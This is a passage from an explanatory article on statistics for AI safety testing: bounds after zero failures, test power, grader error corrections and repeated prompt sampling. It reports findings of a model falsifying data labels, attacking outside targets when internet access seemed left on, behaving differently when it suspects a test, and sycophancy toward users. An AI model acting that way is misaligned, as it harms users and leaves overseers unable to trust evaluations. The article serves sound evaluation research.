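Twelve years later, surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to well-known series of appendix and gallbladder removals. They looked for injuries to major blood vessels that had led to death or the loss of a limb, and no series reported one. The upper bound ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations, for a series of about 750 patients, to 12 in 100, for a series of about 25. Eypasch and colleagues called it "premature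 or even irresponsible" to declare an operation the method of choice on the basis of a single such study. They also warned against the opposite error of judging a surgeon more dangerous because a small series gives a higher bound, since the bound is higher only because there is less evidence.

Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for samples above 30. With fewer conversations, the exact formula is easy enough to use. Other problems are more serious because they make the bound too low, and a larger sample may not solve them.

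Selective reporting can make clean sessions misleading. If the true failure rate is 5.8 percent and 100 testers each run 50 conversations, about five of them will see no failures. If only those five post their results, readers will see five seemingly independent reports that the model is safe. Pooling them into 250 clean conversations would give an upper bound of 1.2 percent, far below the true rate.

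Checking many behaviors at once raises the chance of being wrong about at least one of them. Suppose a tester reads the same 50 conversations for 20 different faults and finds none. Dividing a 5 percent risk of error equally among the faults allows 0.25 percent for each. The upper bound on each fault's rate is then 1 − 0.0025^(1/50), or 11.3 percent, nearly twice the bound when checking for only one fault.

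The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent and that the grader would have noticed a failure.

### What the tester knew beforehand

As with other confidence intervals, the 95 percent is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that the rate is below 6 percent. Calculating that probability takes a Bayesian analysis, and the result depends on the analysis's starting assumption about the rate, called the prior.

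Suppose the tester first treats all failure rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n conversations with no failures, each rate p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n. Adding up the weights above some rate x and dividing by the total weight gives the probability that the true rate exceeds x. This probability equals (1 − x)^(n + 1). Setting it to 0.05 for n = 50 gives x = 5.7 percent, almost the same as the 6 percent from the rule of three.

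Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that this agreement should not reassure anyone. Statisticians use several priors meant to express ignorance, and these give very different bounds when the sample contains no events. One common choice gives a bound just under 4 percent instead of 5.7 percent. With 20 observations, the bound can be anywhere from nearly 0 to 13.3 percent, depending on the prior. These priors are also hard to believe because they give a 50 percent probability to rates above one half, and hardly anyone thinks a new chatbot is as likely as not to give dangerous medical advice in most conversations.

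Winkler and colleagues take their main example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. A new agent has caused none in 167 people. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's rate. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior whose average is the old rate, 0.15 percent, with a 95 percent probability that the new rate is below 0.75 percent. After 167 people without a reaction, the corresponding bound is 0.11 percent. When they kept the prior's average but varied its strength, the bound changed considerably but never exceeded 0.4 percent.

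A chatbot tester can similarly count experience with earlier versions as, say, 250 clean conversations. After 50 more, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 percent, but it was already about 3/250, or 1.2 percent, before the session. Most of the reassurance comes from the earlier versions, and that evidence applies only if the update didn't change this behavior, which is what the tester set out to check. It therefore seems best to publish the raw count and the rule-of-three bound with any Bayesian result, so that readers who trust the earlier evidence less can substitute their own assumptions.

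Winkler and colleagues also show that a high bound can be the less cautious choice. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If doctors had used 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate, they would have put her chance of having the rare disorder below 2 percent. The average of the updated distribution, 1/14,000, gave a chance of 5.3 percent. Similarly, when an automatic monitor that has made no errors flags its first conversation, assuming the highest plausible false-positive rate can make the warning easier to dismiss.

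### Why rare failures stay unseen

The same formula gives the chance of at least one sighting, 1 − (1 − p)^n. The last column of this table is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Failure rate | Chance of a sighting in 50 | Chance of a sighting in 500 | Conversations for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 92 percent | nearly 100 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 39 percent | 99 percent | 299 |
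| 0.1 percent | 4.9 percent | 39 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 0.5 percent | 4.9 percent | 29,956 |
| 0.001 percent | 0.05 percent | 0.5 percent | 299,572 |

The last column is again close to 3/p. Fewer conversations still give a reasonable chance of seeing a failure, but people tend to overestimate that chance. A failure with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of appearing at least once in 1,000 conversations, so more than a third of testers who ran that many would see none.

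Rates this low occur in practice. Anthropic reported one kind of misbehavior by its model Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. Someone who sampled 50 ordinary conversations would have at most about a 1-in-200 chance of seeing a behavior that rare.

In a service with a million conversations a day, like the imaginary one in the previous section, a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 occurs about 100 times a day. The standard deviation of that count is about √100 = 10, so a day with fewer than 80 failures would be rare. A tester who held 50 conversations a day would need about 600 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one such failure.

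Real services can be much larger. Samaa TV reported in 2025 that, according to OpenAI, users send ChatGPT more than 3 billion messages a day. If 1 message in 10,000 led to a failure, there would be more than 300,000 failures a day. If instead 1 conversation in 10,000 failed, and conversations averaged ten user messages (an illustrative number), there would be more than 30,000. OpenAI has since passed 1 billion active users, according to CTV News, so today's totals are probably higher.

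These volumes also explain why users disagree about a new model. If 1,000 people each hold 50 conversations on launch day, about 5 of them will meet a 1-in-10,000 failure. The other 995 will not, and most attempts to reproduce the failure with fresh prompts will fail too. (Sending the same prompt again is a better check, because the rate for that prompt may be far above the average.)

After 50 conversations with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For a company that handles a million conversations a day, that rate would mean 58,000 failures daily. To show with the same confidence that failures average less than one a day, the company would need about 3 million conversations with no failures, or three full days of its traffic.

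### One failure in fifty

Now suppose that one of the 50 conversations does contain the failure. The observed rate is 2 percent, but a single case says very little about the true one. The exact 95 percent interval, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, comes from two equations. At its lower end, the chance of seeing one failure or more is 2.5 percent:

1 − (1 − p)^50 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.975^(1/50) = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent

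At its upper end, the chance of seeing one failure or none is 2.5 percent:

(1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49 = 0.025, so p = 0.106, or 10.6 percent

The second equation has no simple solution, but you can solve it quickly by trial and error in a spreadsheet. The upper end is about 210 times the lower. At a million conversations a day, the failure could be happening anywhere from 500 to 106,000 times a day.

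The tester can also extend the rule of three to sessions with a few failures. The one-sided 95 percent upper bounds are approximately 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. In a session of 50 conversations, one failure raises the exact bound from 5.8 percent to 9.1 percent.

After seeing even one failure, the tester knows that the model can fail in this way. A clean session could not have ruled that out. But a single failure can badly exaggerate the rate, as with the alarms in small samples. When the true rate is 0.1 percent, a tester who sees a failure in 50 conversations will observe a rate of at least 2 percent, which is at least 20 times the true rate.

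### Kaur's audit of safety tests

Standard safety tests are larger than a launch-day session, but many have only a few hundred prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight of these standard tests. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Bandana Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, APIsec Research Labs, used the number of prompts in each test to calculate what it could detect at assumed failure rates. Kaur did not run the tests on any model.

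The power to detect a fall in the rate of harmful replies from 1 percent to 0.5 percent ranged from 14.9 percent for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3 percent for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. Power was 22.6 percent for AdvBench, with 520 prompts, and 18.7 percent for HarmBench, with 400. Kaur calls these two the most widely cited adversarial tests. Detecting the halving with 80 percent power in a two-sided test would take 4,670 prompts per model, almost the same as the number given earlier for a doubling from 0.5 to 1 percent.

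Kaur acknowledges that putting all eight tests on one scale is a simplification. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests used to check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The low power also depends on the assumed rate of harmful replies. If that rate is 8 percent, half of the tests have enough prompts to detect a halving.

A test with too little power to compare two models can still put an upper bound on one model's rate of harmful replies. If a model gives no harmful reply to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the exact upper bound is 0.57 percent, or 1 in 174. With 2,100 prompts and no harmful replies, the bound is 0.14 percent, or 1 in 701. Whether such a bound is low enough depends on the harm. A model with a true rate of 1 percent would pass all 520 prompts 0.5 percent of the time, while a model with a rate of 0.1 percent would pass them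 all 59.4 percent of the time.

Kaur then asks how much a clean run should change someone's mind, and compares it with a run that contains a single harmful reply. Kaur takes two possible rates, one half the other, and divides the probability of the result under one rate by its probability under the other. For rates of 1 and 0.5 percent and 520 prompts, the probability of a clean run is 0.99^520 = 0.0054 under the higher rate and 0.995^520 = 0.0738 under the lower, which makes it 13.7 times as likely under the lower rate. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now put a probability of about 93 percent on the lower one.

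The audit reports these comparisons in bits, a logarithmic unit. Converted back to ratios, they are:

| Rates compared | No harmful reply in 520 | One harmful reply in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0.5 percent | 13.7 times as likely under the lower rate | 6.8 times as likely under the lower rate |
| 0.5 or 0.25 percent | 3.7 times as likely under the lower rate | 1.8 times as likely under the lower rate |
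| 0.1 or 0.05 percent | 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate | 1.5 times as likely under the higher rate |
| 0.01 or 0.005 percent | 1.03 times as likely under the lower rate | 1.95 times as likely under the higher rate |

When harmful replies are fairly common, a run without any is surprising and therefore informative. When they are very rare, a run would usually be clean at either rate, so a clean run barely changes the odds between the two rates, while one harmful reply nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. For a run of n prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful reply if the higher rate is above about ln 2/n = 0.693/n, and weaker evidence if it is below. With 520 prompts, that threshold is 0.133 percent.

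At the top of the table, a clean run and a single harmful reply are both evidence for the lower rate. A model with a 1 percent rate should produce about five harmful replies in 520, so seeing only one favors the lower rate. A single harmful reply becomes neutral at about 0.27 percent, twice the crossing rate. A clean run outweighs a harmful reply that counts against the model only between 0.133 and 0.27 percent. For the tester with 50 conversations, the same formulas give a crossing rate of 1.4 percent and a neutral point of 2.8 percent.

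The evidence needed depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily. A run with no failures must then be 100 times as likely under the lower failure rate as under the higher one. That takes 915 prompts if the rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, 9,204 if both are ten times lower, and 92,097 if both are a hundred times lower. At low enough rates, enlarging a fixed set of prompts is no longer practical.

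A skilled attacker may need fewer trials. If a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time, a single failed campaign is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely with the acceptable model. Kaur calculates that matching this ratio would take about 4,400 fixed prompts if the two models had failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent. But the 90 and 10 percent are invented, and laboratories almost never report such figures for their own campaigns. A campaign counts as one trial however many messages the attacker sends, because each message builds on the last, so an expert who tries 100 attacks in one campaign and fails can't claim an upper bound of 3 percent.

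### Zero counts in laboratory reports

AI companies publish zero counts from much larger samples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the model took over past coding tasks from the company's own staff. A monitor graded the model's conduct on 54,218 tasks for severity, from 0 to 4. It never assigned the top grade, which was for actions that were part of a broader misaligned plan. The upper bound is 3/54,218 = 0.0055 percent, or about 1 in 18,000. If the model did a million such tasks a day, this bound would allow up to 55 top-grade flags daily.

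The safety research group Apollo Research also tested Astra before its release. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in none of the 20,000 runs whose prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. That gives an upper bound of 0.015 percent, or about 1 in 6,700, on the falsification rate in such runs.

Both bounds are far tighter than a private tester could achieve, and both come with exact counts, which many published results lack. In OpenAI's table of tests in realistic workplaces, Astra has a rate of 0.0 percent for destructive actions and several other kinds of misconduct. Without the number of runs, a reader cannot calculate a bound, and 0.0 percent could be a small rate rounded to zero. In a preliminary review of nine public reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials.

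Zero counts are especially unhelpful for comparing models. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small model further to write safer code for checking passwords and other secrets. Both before and after this training, 2,000 runs typically produced no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate was 0.15 percent in both cases, so it was impossible to tell whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that failures had become rarer. Indirect methods can estimate such rates with fewer runs, but they require access to the model's internal probabilities.

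### The prompts behind the bound

A clean session puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kind of conversation the tester sampled. The prompts in Apollo's 20,000 clean runs explained the harm. In 10,000 other runs of the same task, the prompts left out that explanation, and Astra falsified labels in 17 runs, or 0.17 percent. At that rate, the 20,000 runs would have contained about 34 falsifications. The bound of 0.015 percent from the clean runs is therefore valid only for prompts that include the explanation, since the rate observed without it was about eleven times the bound.

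The UK government's AI Security Institute found a larger difference in its tests. It gave Astra hard security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A tester who tried 50 runs with the stricter instructions would see no attack 82 percent of the time (0.996^50). With the original instructions, about one in 600 50-run sessions would show no attack.

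If the tester's 50 clean conversations represent 90 percent of real use, the 5.8 percent bound applies only to that part. The rate in the untested 10 percent could be anything up to 100 percent, so the bound on the overall rate is 0.9 × 5.8 + 0.1 × 100 = 15.2 percent. Even a million clean conversations of the tested kind would leave it just over 10 percent. To get below 10 percent, the tester has to sample the missing conversations or have some other reason to believe that the model behaves similarly in them.

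Safety tests often differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The difference is partly intentional, since the tests imitate attackers. The test prompts may be close to real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

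The model may also notice that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long the model was allowed to think. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, the share that mentioned a possible test was 9.6 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real conversations but never when it recognizes a test, running more tests that it recognizes will keep lowering the calculated bound while the real rate stays at 1 percent.

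## Sycophancy experiments and the cost of grading errors

Researchers who study sycophancy usually collect far more replies than a launch-day tester. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 10,022 conversations, and *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), on models that yield to false medical claims, covers 1.2 million trials. But studies divide their totals among models and conditions, so the sample for a single comparison can still be small. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 390 sycophancy scenarios per model. Two independent samples of that size can detect a change of about 10 percentage points from a 50 percent baseline with 80 percent power.

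### Six models under pressure

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested whether models become more sycophantic when someone asks them to reconsider. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated, was truthful or deceptive. Each model worked under four conditions: a single answer, a neutral "Are you sure?", a contradiction from the user, and a round of listing reasons for and against. The experiment produced 4,800 judgments, 200 for each model in each condition.

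The main measure is truth-bias, the share of reviews that a model calls truthful. Jittham counts a rise above the single-answer condition as sycophancy, and reports that contradiction raised truth-bias by 12.8 points over all six models. The six models' individual increases average only 11.2 points, although the two figures should match because every model judged the same number of reviews. The increase is clear even at 11.2 points, which is 5.7 standard errors with 1,200 judgments per condition. This calculation treats the judgments as independent, although all six models read the same reviews.

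Results for single models are much less certain. With 200 replies per condition, a test has 80 percent power only if the rise from a 50 percent baseline is about 14 points or more. The observed rises ran from 4 to 15 points. Jittham puts the power for single models at 0.42 to 0.80. The lowest figure matches the result for GPT-4.1, whose truth-bias rose from 92.5 to 96.5 percent (p = 0.126). That result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 resists pressure, since its truth-bias could have risen by at most 7.5 points. The power figures also appear to be retrospective, and retrospective figures add little to the p-values.

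Truth-bias is an odd measure of giving in, because a model that started at 50 percent and reversed every answer would still end at 50 percent. A more direct measure is how often a model abandoned a correct answer. On average, models abandoned a correct answer in 19.4 percent of trials and a wrong one in 6.1 percent. Those figures imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but the paper reports a fall of 6.3. The figures are inconsistent unless the models' first answers differed between conditions, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

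### Websites and programming interfaces

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) compared a chatbot's replies on its website with the replies developers get from the same model through its programming interface (API). They tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's self-image when criticism is warranted.

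The tests for three kinds of social sycophancy used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be at fault. An older model, GPT-4o, checked whether each reply validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's framing. The test for the fourth kind, moral sycophancy, used 1,000 other conflicts, each told from both sides. A model showed moral sycophancy if it told both parties they were not at fault.

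Before collecting data, Klem and Peters calculated that they would need 796 observations per condition to detect a difference between 50 and 57 percent with 80 percent power. The sample-size formula for two models gives the same number. With 1,000 prompts per condition, they could detect a difference of about 6 points. They ran each prompt three times on the websites and added a second API setting for three models, which brought the total to 19,000 open-ended replies. GPT-4o graded each reply three times, once for each kind of sycophancy, for a total of 57,000 judgments. The moral test added 38,000 one-word replies.

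Averaged over the four kinds, sycophancy was more common on the website than through the API for three models: 81.6 against 63.6 percent for ChatGPT, 63.8 against 45.4 for Claude, and 57.4 against 47.1 for Gemini. DeepSeek was less sycophantic on the website, mainly because its moral sycophancy was 43.0 percent there and 82.3 percent through the API. Most of these gaps are far above the detection limit. One gap near the limit was in how often Gemini accepted the user's framing, which was lower on the website by 5.2, 3.0 and 5.2 points in the three runs. The 3.0-point difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

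Software could score Jittham's replies and the moral test because the answers were single words. GPT-4o graded the other three kinds, so Klem and Peters had two people grade 100 replies as a check. One person found that the model accepted the user's framing in 31 percent of replies and the other found 36 percent, compared with 53 percent in GPT-4o's grades.

### How grading errors shrink a difference

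A grader's sensitivity is the share of sycophantic replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other replies that it leaves unflagged. A grader can often agree with human labels and still do poorly on either measure. If 5 percent of replies are sycophantic, a grader that never flags anything agrees 95 percent of the time with a human who labels every reply correctly.

If the true rate is θ, flags come from two groups of replies:

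observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

A grader with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity flags 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25 percent of replies when the true rate is 5 percent, and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5 percent when it is 10 percent. The 5-point rise shrinks to 4.25 points, and the higher observed rates have more random variation. With these rates, the sample-size formula gives 875 replies per model, twice the 435 that a perfect grader needs. A tester who plans for 435 and uses this grader has 51 percent power instead of 80 percent.

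| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rates for a true rise from 5 to 10 percent | Replies per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 5 and 10 percent | 435 |
| 90 percent | 100 percent | 4.5 and 9 percent | 487 |
| 100 percent | 95 percent | 9.75 and 14.5 percent | 741 |
| 90 percent | 95 percent | 9.25 and 13.5 percent | 875 |
| 80 percent | 90 percent | 13.5 and 17 percent | 1,656 |

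False flags cost more than missed cases because there are so many more ordinary replies to flag by mistake.

Real sycophancy graders can be worse than any in the table. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories, compares its sycophancy grader with human labels on 50 samples. The published percentages imply that the grader flagged 25 of 31 failures (81 percent sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 5 of 19 acceptable replies (74 percent specificity). With only 19 acceptable replies, the 95 percent interval for the specificity runs from 49 to 91 percent.

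The same calculation applies to Klem and Peters. Their two human graders agreed on 83 replies for framing, 25 with the behavior and 58 without. GPT-4o flagged 19 of the 25 and 24 of the 58, so its sensitivity was 76 percent and its specificity 59 percent. With such a grader, detecting a rise in the behavior from 5 to 10 percent would take about 12,900 replies per model.

These estimates treat the human labels as correct, but some apparent grader errors are probably human errors. Pulipaka and colleagues report that their grader agreed with the human labels on their validation set more closely than people agreed with one another (0.75 against 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

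### Mostly false alarms

For rare behaviors, even a very good grader produces mostly false flags. Suppose a behavior occurs in 0.1 percent of replies, and the grader has 90 percent sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Among 100,000 replies, 100 show the behavior and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the other 99,900, or 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8 percent, are correct.

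If the true rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the observed rate rises only from 1.089 to 1.178 percent. Detecting that increase takes about 222,000 replies per model, compared with 23,500 with a perfect grader. A drift in the grader's false-positive rate from 1 to 1.1 percent would produce nearly the same rise with no change in the model.

A person can solve much of this by rereading the flagged replies. If the rereading removes every false flag, the only grading error left is the 10 percent of cases that the grader misses, and the test needs about 26,100 replies per model. The grader would flag roughly 590 replies across both models, which a person could reread in a few days at most.

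Rereading flagged conversations can't recover failures that the grader missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, the automatic grader flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Overall, it detected about a fifth of the defect patterns. Missed failures also weaken the bound from a session with no flags. After 50 conversations without a flag, the 5.8 percent bound applies to the rate of flagged failures. If the grader catches one failure in five, the bound on the true rate is 5.8/0.2 = 29 percent.

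### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A tester who knows the grader's error rates can work backward from the observed rate to the true one. Solving the equation above for θ gives:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 9.25 percent, this gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 0.05, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders.

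In practice, the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have also labeled, and those estimates add their own uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. With n graded replies, m₁ human-labeled sycophantic replies and m₀ human-labeled ordinary ones, and with p for the observed rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, it is:

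[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 1,000 graded replies and 100 human labels of each kind, the three terms in the numerator are 0.000084, 0.000429 and 0.000002, and the standard error is √0.000515/0.85 = 0.027, or 2.7 points. The 95 percent interval around the corrected rate of 5 percent runs from slightly below 0 to slightly above 10 percent. Grading a million more replies would remove only the first term and leave a standard error of 2.4 points. Raising the number of labeled ordinary replies from 100 to 1,000 instead would cut the standard error to 1.3 points. For rare behaviors, most human labels should go to ordinary replies.

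With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a film catalog where specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

How the tester picks the replies for labeling also matters. Huang and colleagues balanced their 500 validation replies, where possible, between those that the grader had flagged and those it had not. This is an efficient way to learn what share of flags are right, but it can badly misstate sensitivity. Suppose 13.6 percent of flags and 13.6 percent of the unflagged replies are wrong, which fits the 86.4 percent agreement they found. If the grader flags 10 percent of all replies, then out of every 100 replies it catches 8.6 sycophantic ones and misses 12.2. Its sensitivity is 41 percent. (The tester can avoid the problem by weighting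 each group by its share of all replies.)

Correcting for grading errors doesn't restore the lost statistical power. When both models have the same error rates, the correction divides the observed difference by 0.85, but the standard error grows by at least the same factor. Distinguishing a 5 percent rate from a 10 percent rate therefore still takes about 875 replies per model.

### Graders that treat two models differently

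Everything so far assumes the grader makes the same errors on both models. An update can break that assumption by changing how a model writes. Huang and colleagues found that their grader and human labelers disagreed most often about replies that acknowledged a user's feelings without clearly endorsing the user's view, or that partly validated the user and then added a qualification. If a new model writes more such replies, the grader may flag more replies even though the model is no more sycophantic.

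Suppose both models have a true rate of 5 percent, but the grader's false-positive rate is 5 percent on the old model's replies and 7 percent on the new one's. If the grader's sensitivity is 90 percent for both, the observed rates are 9.25 and 11.15 percent. A test reports this false change about 29 percent of the time with 1,000 replies per model and more than 99 percent of the time with 10,000, because a larger sample reduces random error but does not correct the grader's bias.

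Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which grading errors reversed the ranking of two models. Two small older models answered multiple-choice biology questions with known answers, and Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5. The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the correct one. One grader, Mistral Large, accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct solutions but only 75 percent of Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen, with a 95 percent interval of 7.9 to 17.3 points.

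Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model moved the estimate close to zero, but the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points worse to 53 points better. Another method, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the grader only to refine them, got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at about 15 points. The graders in this example were unusually poor, and Fiedler found milder distortions in mathematics.

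The website study also shows signs of uneven grading. A grader with 76 percent sensitivity should flag about 76 percent of replies even if every reply shows the behavior, yet GPT-4o flagged 92.7 percent of the replies from ChatGPT's website for accepting the user's framing. The sensitivity estimate comes from 19 of 25 audited replies, and its 95 percent interval ends at 91 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Either the audited replies were unrepresentative or the grader's sensitivity varies between models or access modes. Grading still can't explain the whole result, because the moral test used no grader and also found a large gap for ChatGPT, 44.6 percent on the website against 20.4 percent through the API.

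Changing the grader can affect the measured sycophancy rate more than changing the model. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), one grader labeled 6.67 percent of a set of replies sycophantic, and another labeled 35.30 percent of the same replies sycophantic. The graders seemed to differ mainly over answers that neither endorsed nor refuted a false claim. An update that made a model hedge more often could therefore raise the rate measured by the second grader but barely change the rate measured by the first.

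Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity and specificity separately on each model's replies to guard against uneven grading. For small changes, this requires many human labels. Detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 5 and 7 percent takes 2,213 human-labeled ordinary replies from each model. Having people grade the 435 replies per model that the original comparison needs would require less labeling, if their judgments are steady enough.

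### Unstable graders and drifting standards

A grader can also give different verdicts on the same case. Weng and colleagues tested models that grade agents for safety, giving each model the same case and instructions three times at temperature 0. The share of verdict pairs that differed ranged from 0.7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar rate to GPT-5.4-mini, at 6.3 percent.

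Software settings can make grading less consistent. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined grading software from Japan's AI Safety Institute that left the temperature unset, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. On some borderline items, up to about half of the verdicts disagreed over 20 identical runs. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but the verdicts on one or two of the seven borderline items still changed between runs.

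Random reversals of this kind lower the grader's sensitivity and specificity, so they make a real difference look smaller and raise the number of replies needed to detect it. They don't create a false difference if they are equally common for both models. A change in the grader's instructions is more dangerous because it can push verdicts in one direction. When Weng and colleagues reworded the safety policy without changing its meaning, the share of verdicts that changed was up to 9.1 percentage points higher than in identical reruns. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32 to 71 percent of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. A laboratory that edits its grading instructions between two model versions has to regrade the old replies before comparing them.

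Consistency also doesn't show that a grader is right. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as graders, including on tasks where they chose the better of two replies. Two of the models gave nearly the same verdicts every time but were strongly biased by which reply came first. Rerunning such a grader would reproduce its bias almost perfectly.

A human tester's standard can drift, with the same effect as editing the grading instructions. Suppose 10 percent of replies are borderline, and a tester counts a quarter of them as sycophantic while reading the old model's replies. A month later, after reading complaints that the new model flatters everyone, the tester counts three quarters. The observed rate rises by 5 points, as much as if the real rate had risen from 5 to 10 percent.

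Careful graders can differ by this much. When Klem and Peters had two people apply the same written criteria to the same 100 replies, their rates were 63 and 58 percent for validation, 26 and 30 percent for softened criticism, and 31 and 36 percent for framing. If one of them had graded an old model and the other a new one, the rates would have appeared to change by 4 or 5 points even if the two models behaved identically.

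The tester can prevent much of this by saving the old model's replies, mixing them in random order with the new model's, and grading them all without knowing which model wrote which. Any drift during the session then affects both models about equally. Klem and Peters hid the model and the access mode from their human graders. Human graders also shouldn't see an automatic grader's verdict before giving their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* notes that its labeling form displayed that verdict, which could have biased the human labels toward it. Hiding the model's name doesn't hide its style, so a tester who finds warm replies sycophantic will still rate a warmer model as more sycophantic.

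## Many replies to few prompts

Suppose 1 percent of prompts always make a model fail and the other 99 percent never do, so the overall failure rate is 1 percent. A tester who sends one prompt 300 times has a 99 percent chance of seeing no failures. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 1 percent, but the 300 replies contain no more information than the first one. A tester who sends 300 different prompts once each has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of seeing at least one failure.

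At the opposite extreme, every prompt has the same failure rate, so 300 replies to one prompt are as informative as one reply to each of 300 prompts. Real models fall between these extremes.

### Failures concentrated in a few prompts

In 2026, Broadwater published two studies that sent each prompt to models many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* used 90 prompts, and *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* used about 225. Both took five prompts per risk category from AIR-BENCH 2024, a collection of safety prompts, and tested the same four models, all now old. Each study first collected three replies per prompt at temperature 0, as a conventional safety test might. It then collected 100 replies per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Both studies counted harmful replies,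 unclear refusals and gibberish as failures. They share so much that the second is not an independent replication of the first.

In the 225-prompt study, 81.7 percent of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three replies, although the average failure rate was 14.4 percent. Several prompts produced failures all three times. The worst model failed in 31.9 percent of its replies. If those failures had been independent, only 0.681³ = 32 percent of prompts would have had three replies without a failure. About two-thirds did, which is close to the 68 percent we would expect if each prompt produced either three failures or none. The study's use of temperature 0 probably explains part of this consistency, since it makes repeated replies nearly identical.

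Sampling more replies per prompt reveals more of the prompts on which a model fails occasionally. If a model fails on a prompt 5 percent of the time, three replies will all be clean 86 percent of the time, but 100 replies will all be clean only 0.6 percent of the time. In the 90-prompt study, all four models had a smaller share of prompts without any failure in the repeated sampling than in the three-reply test.

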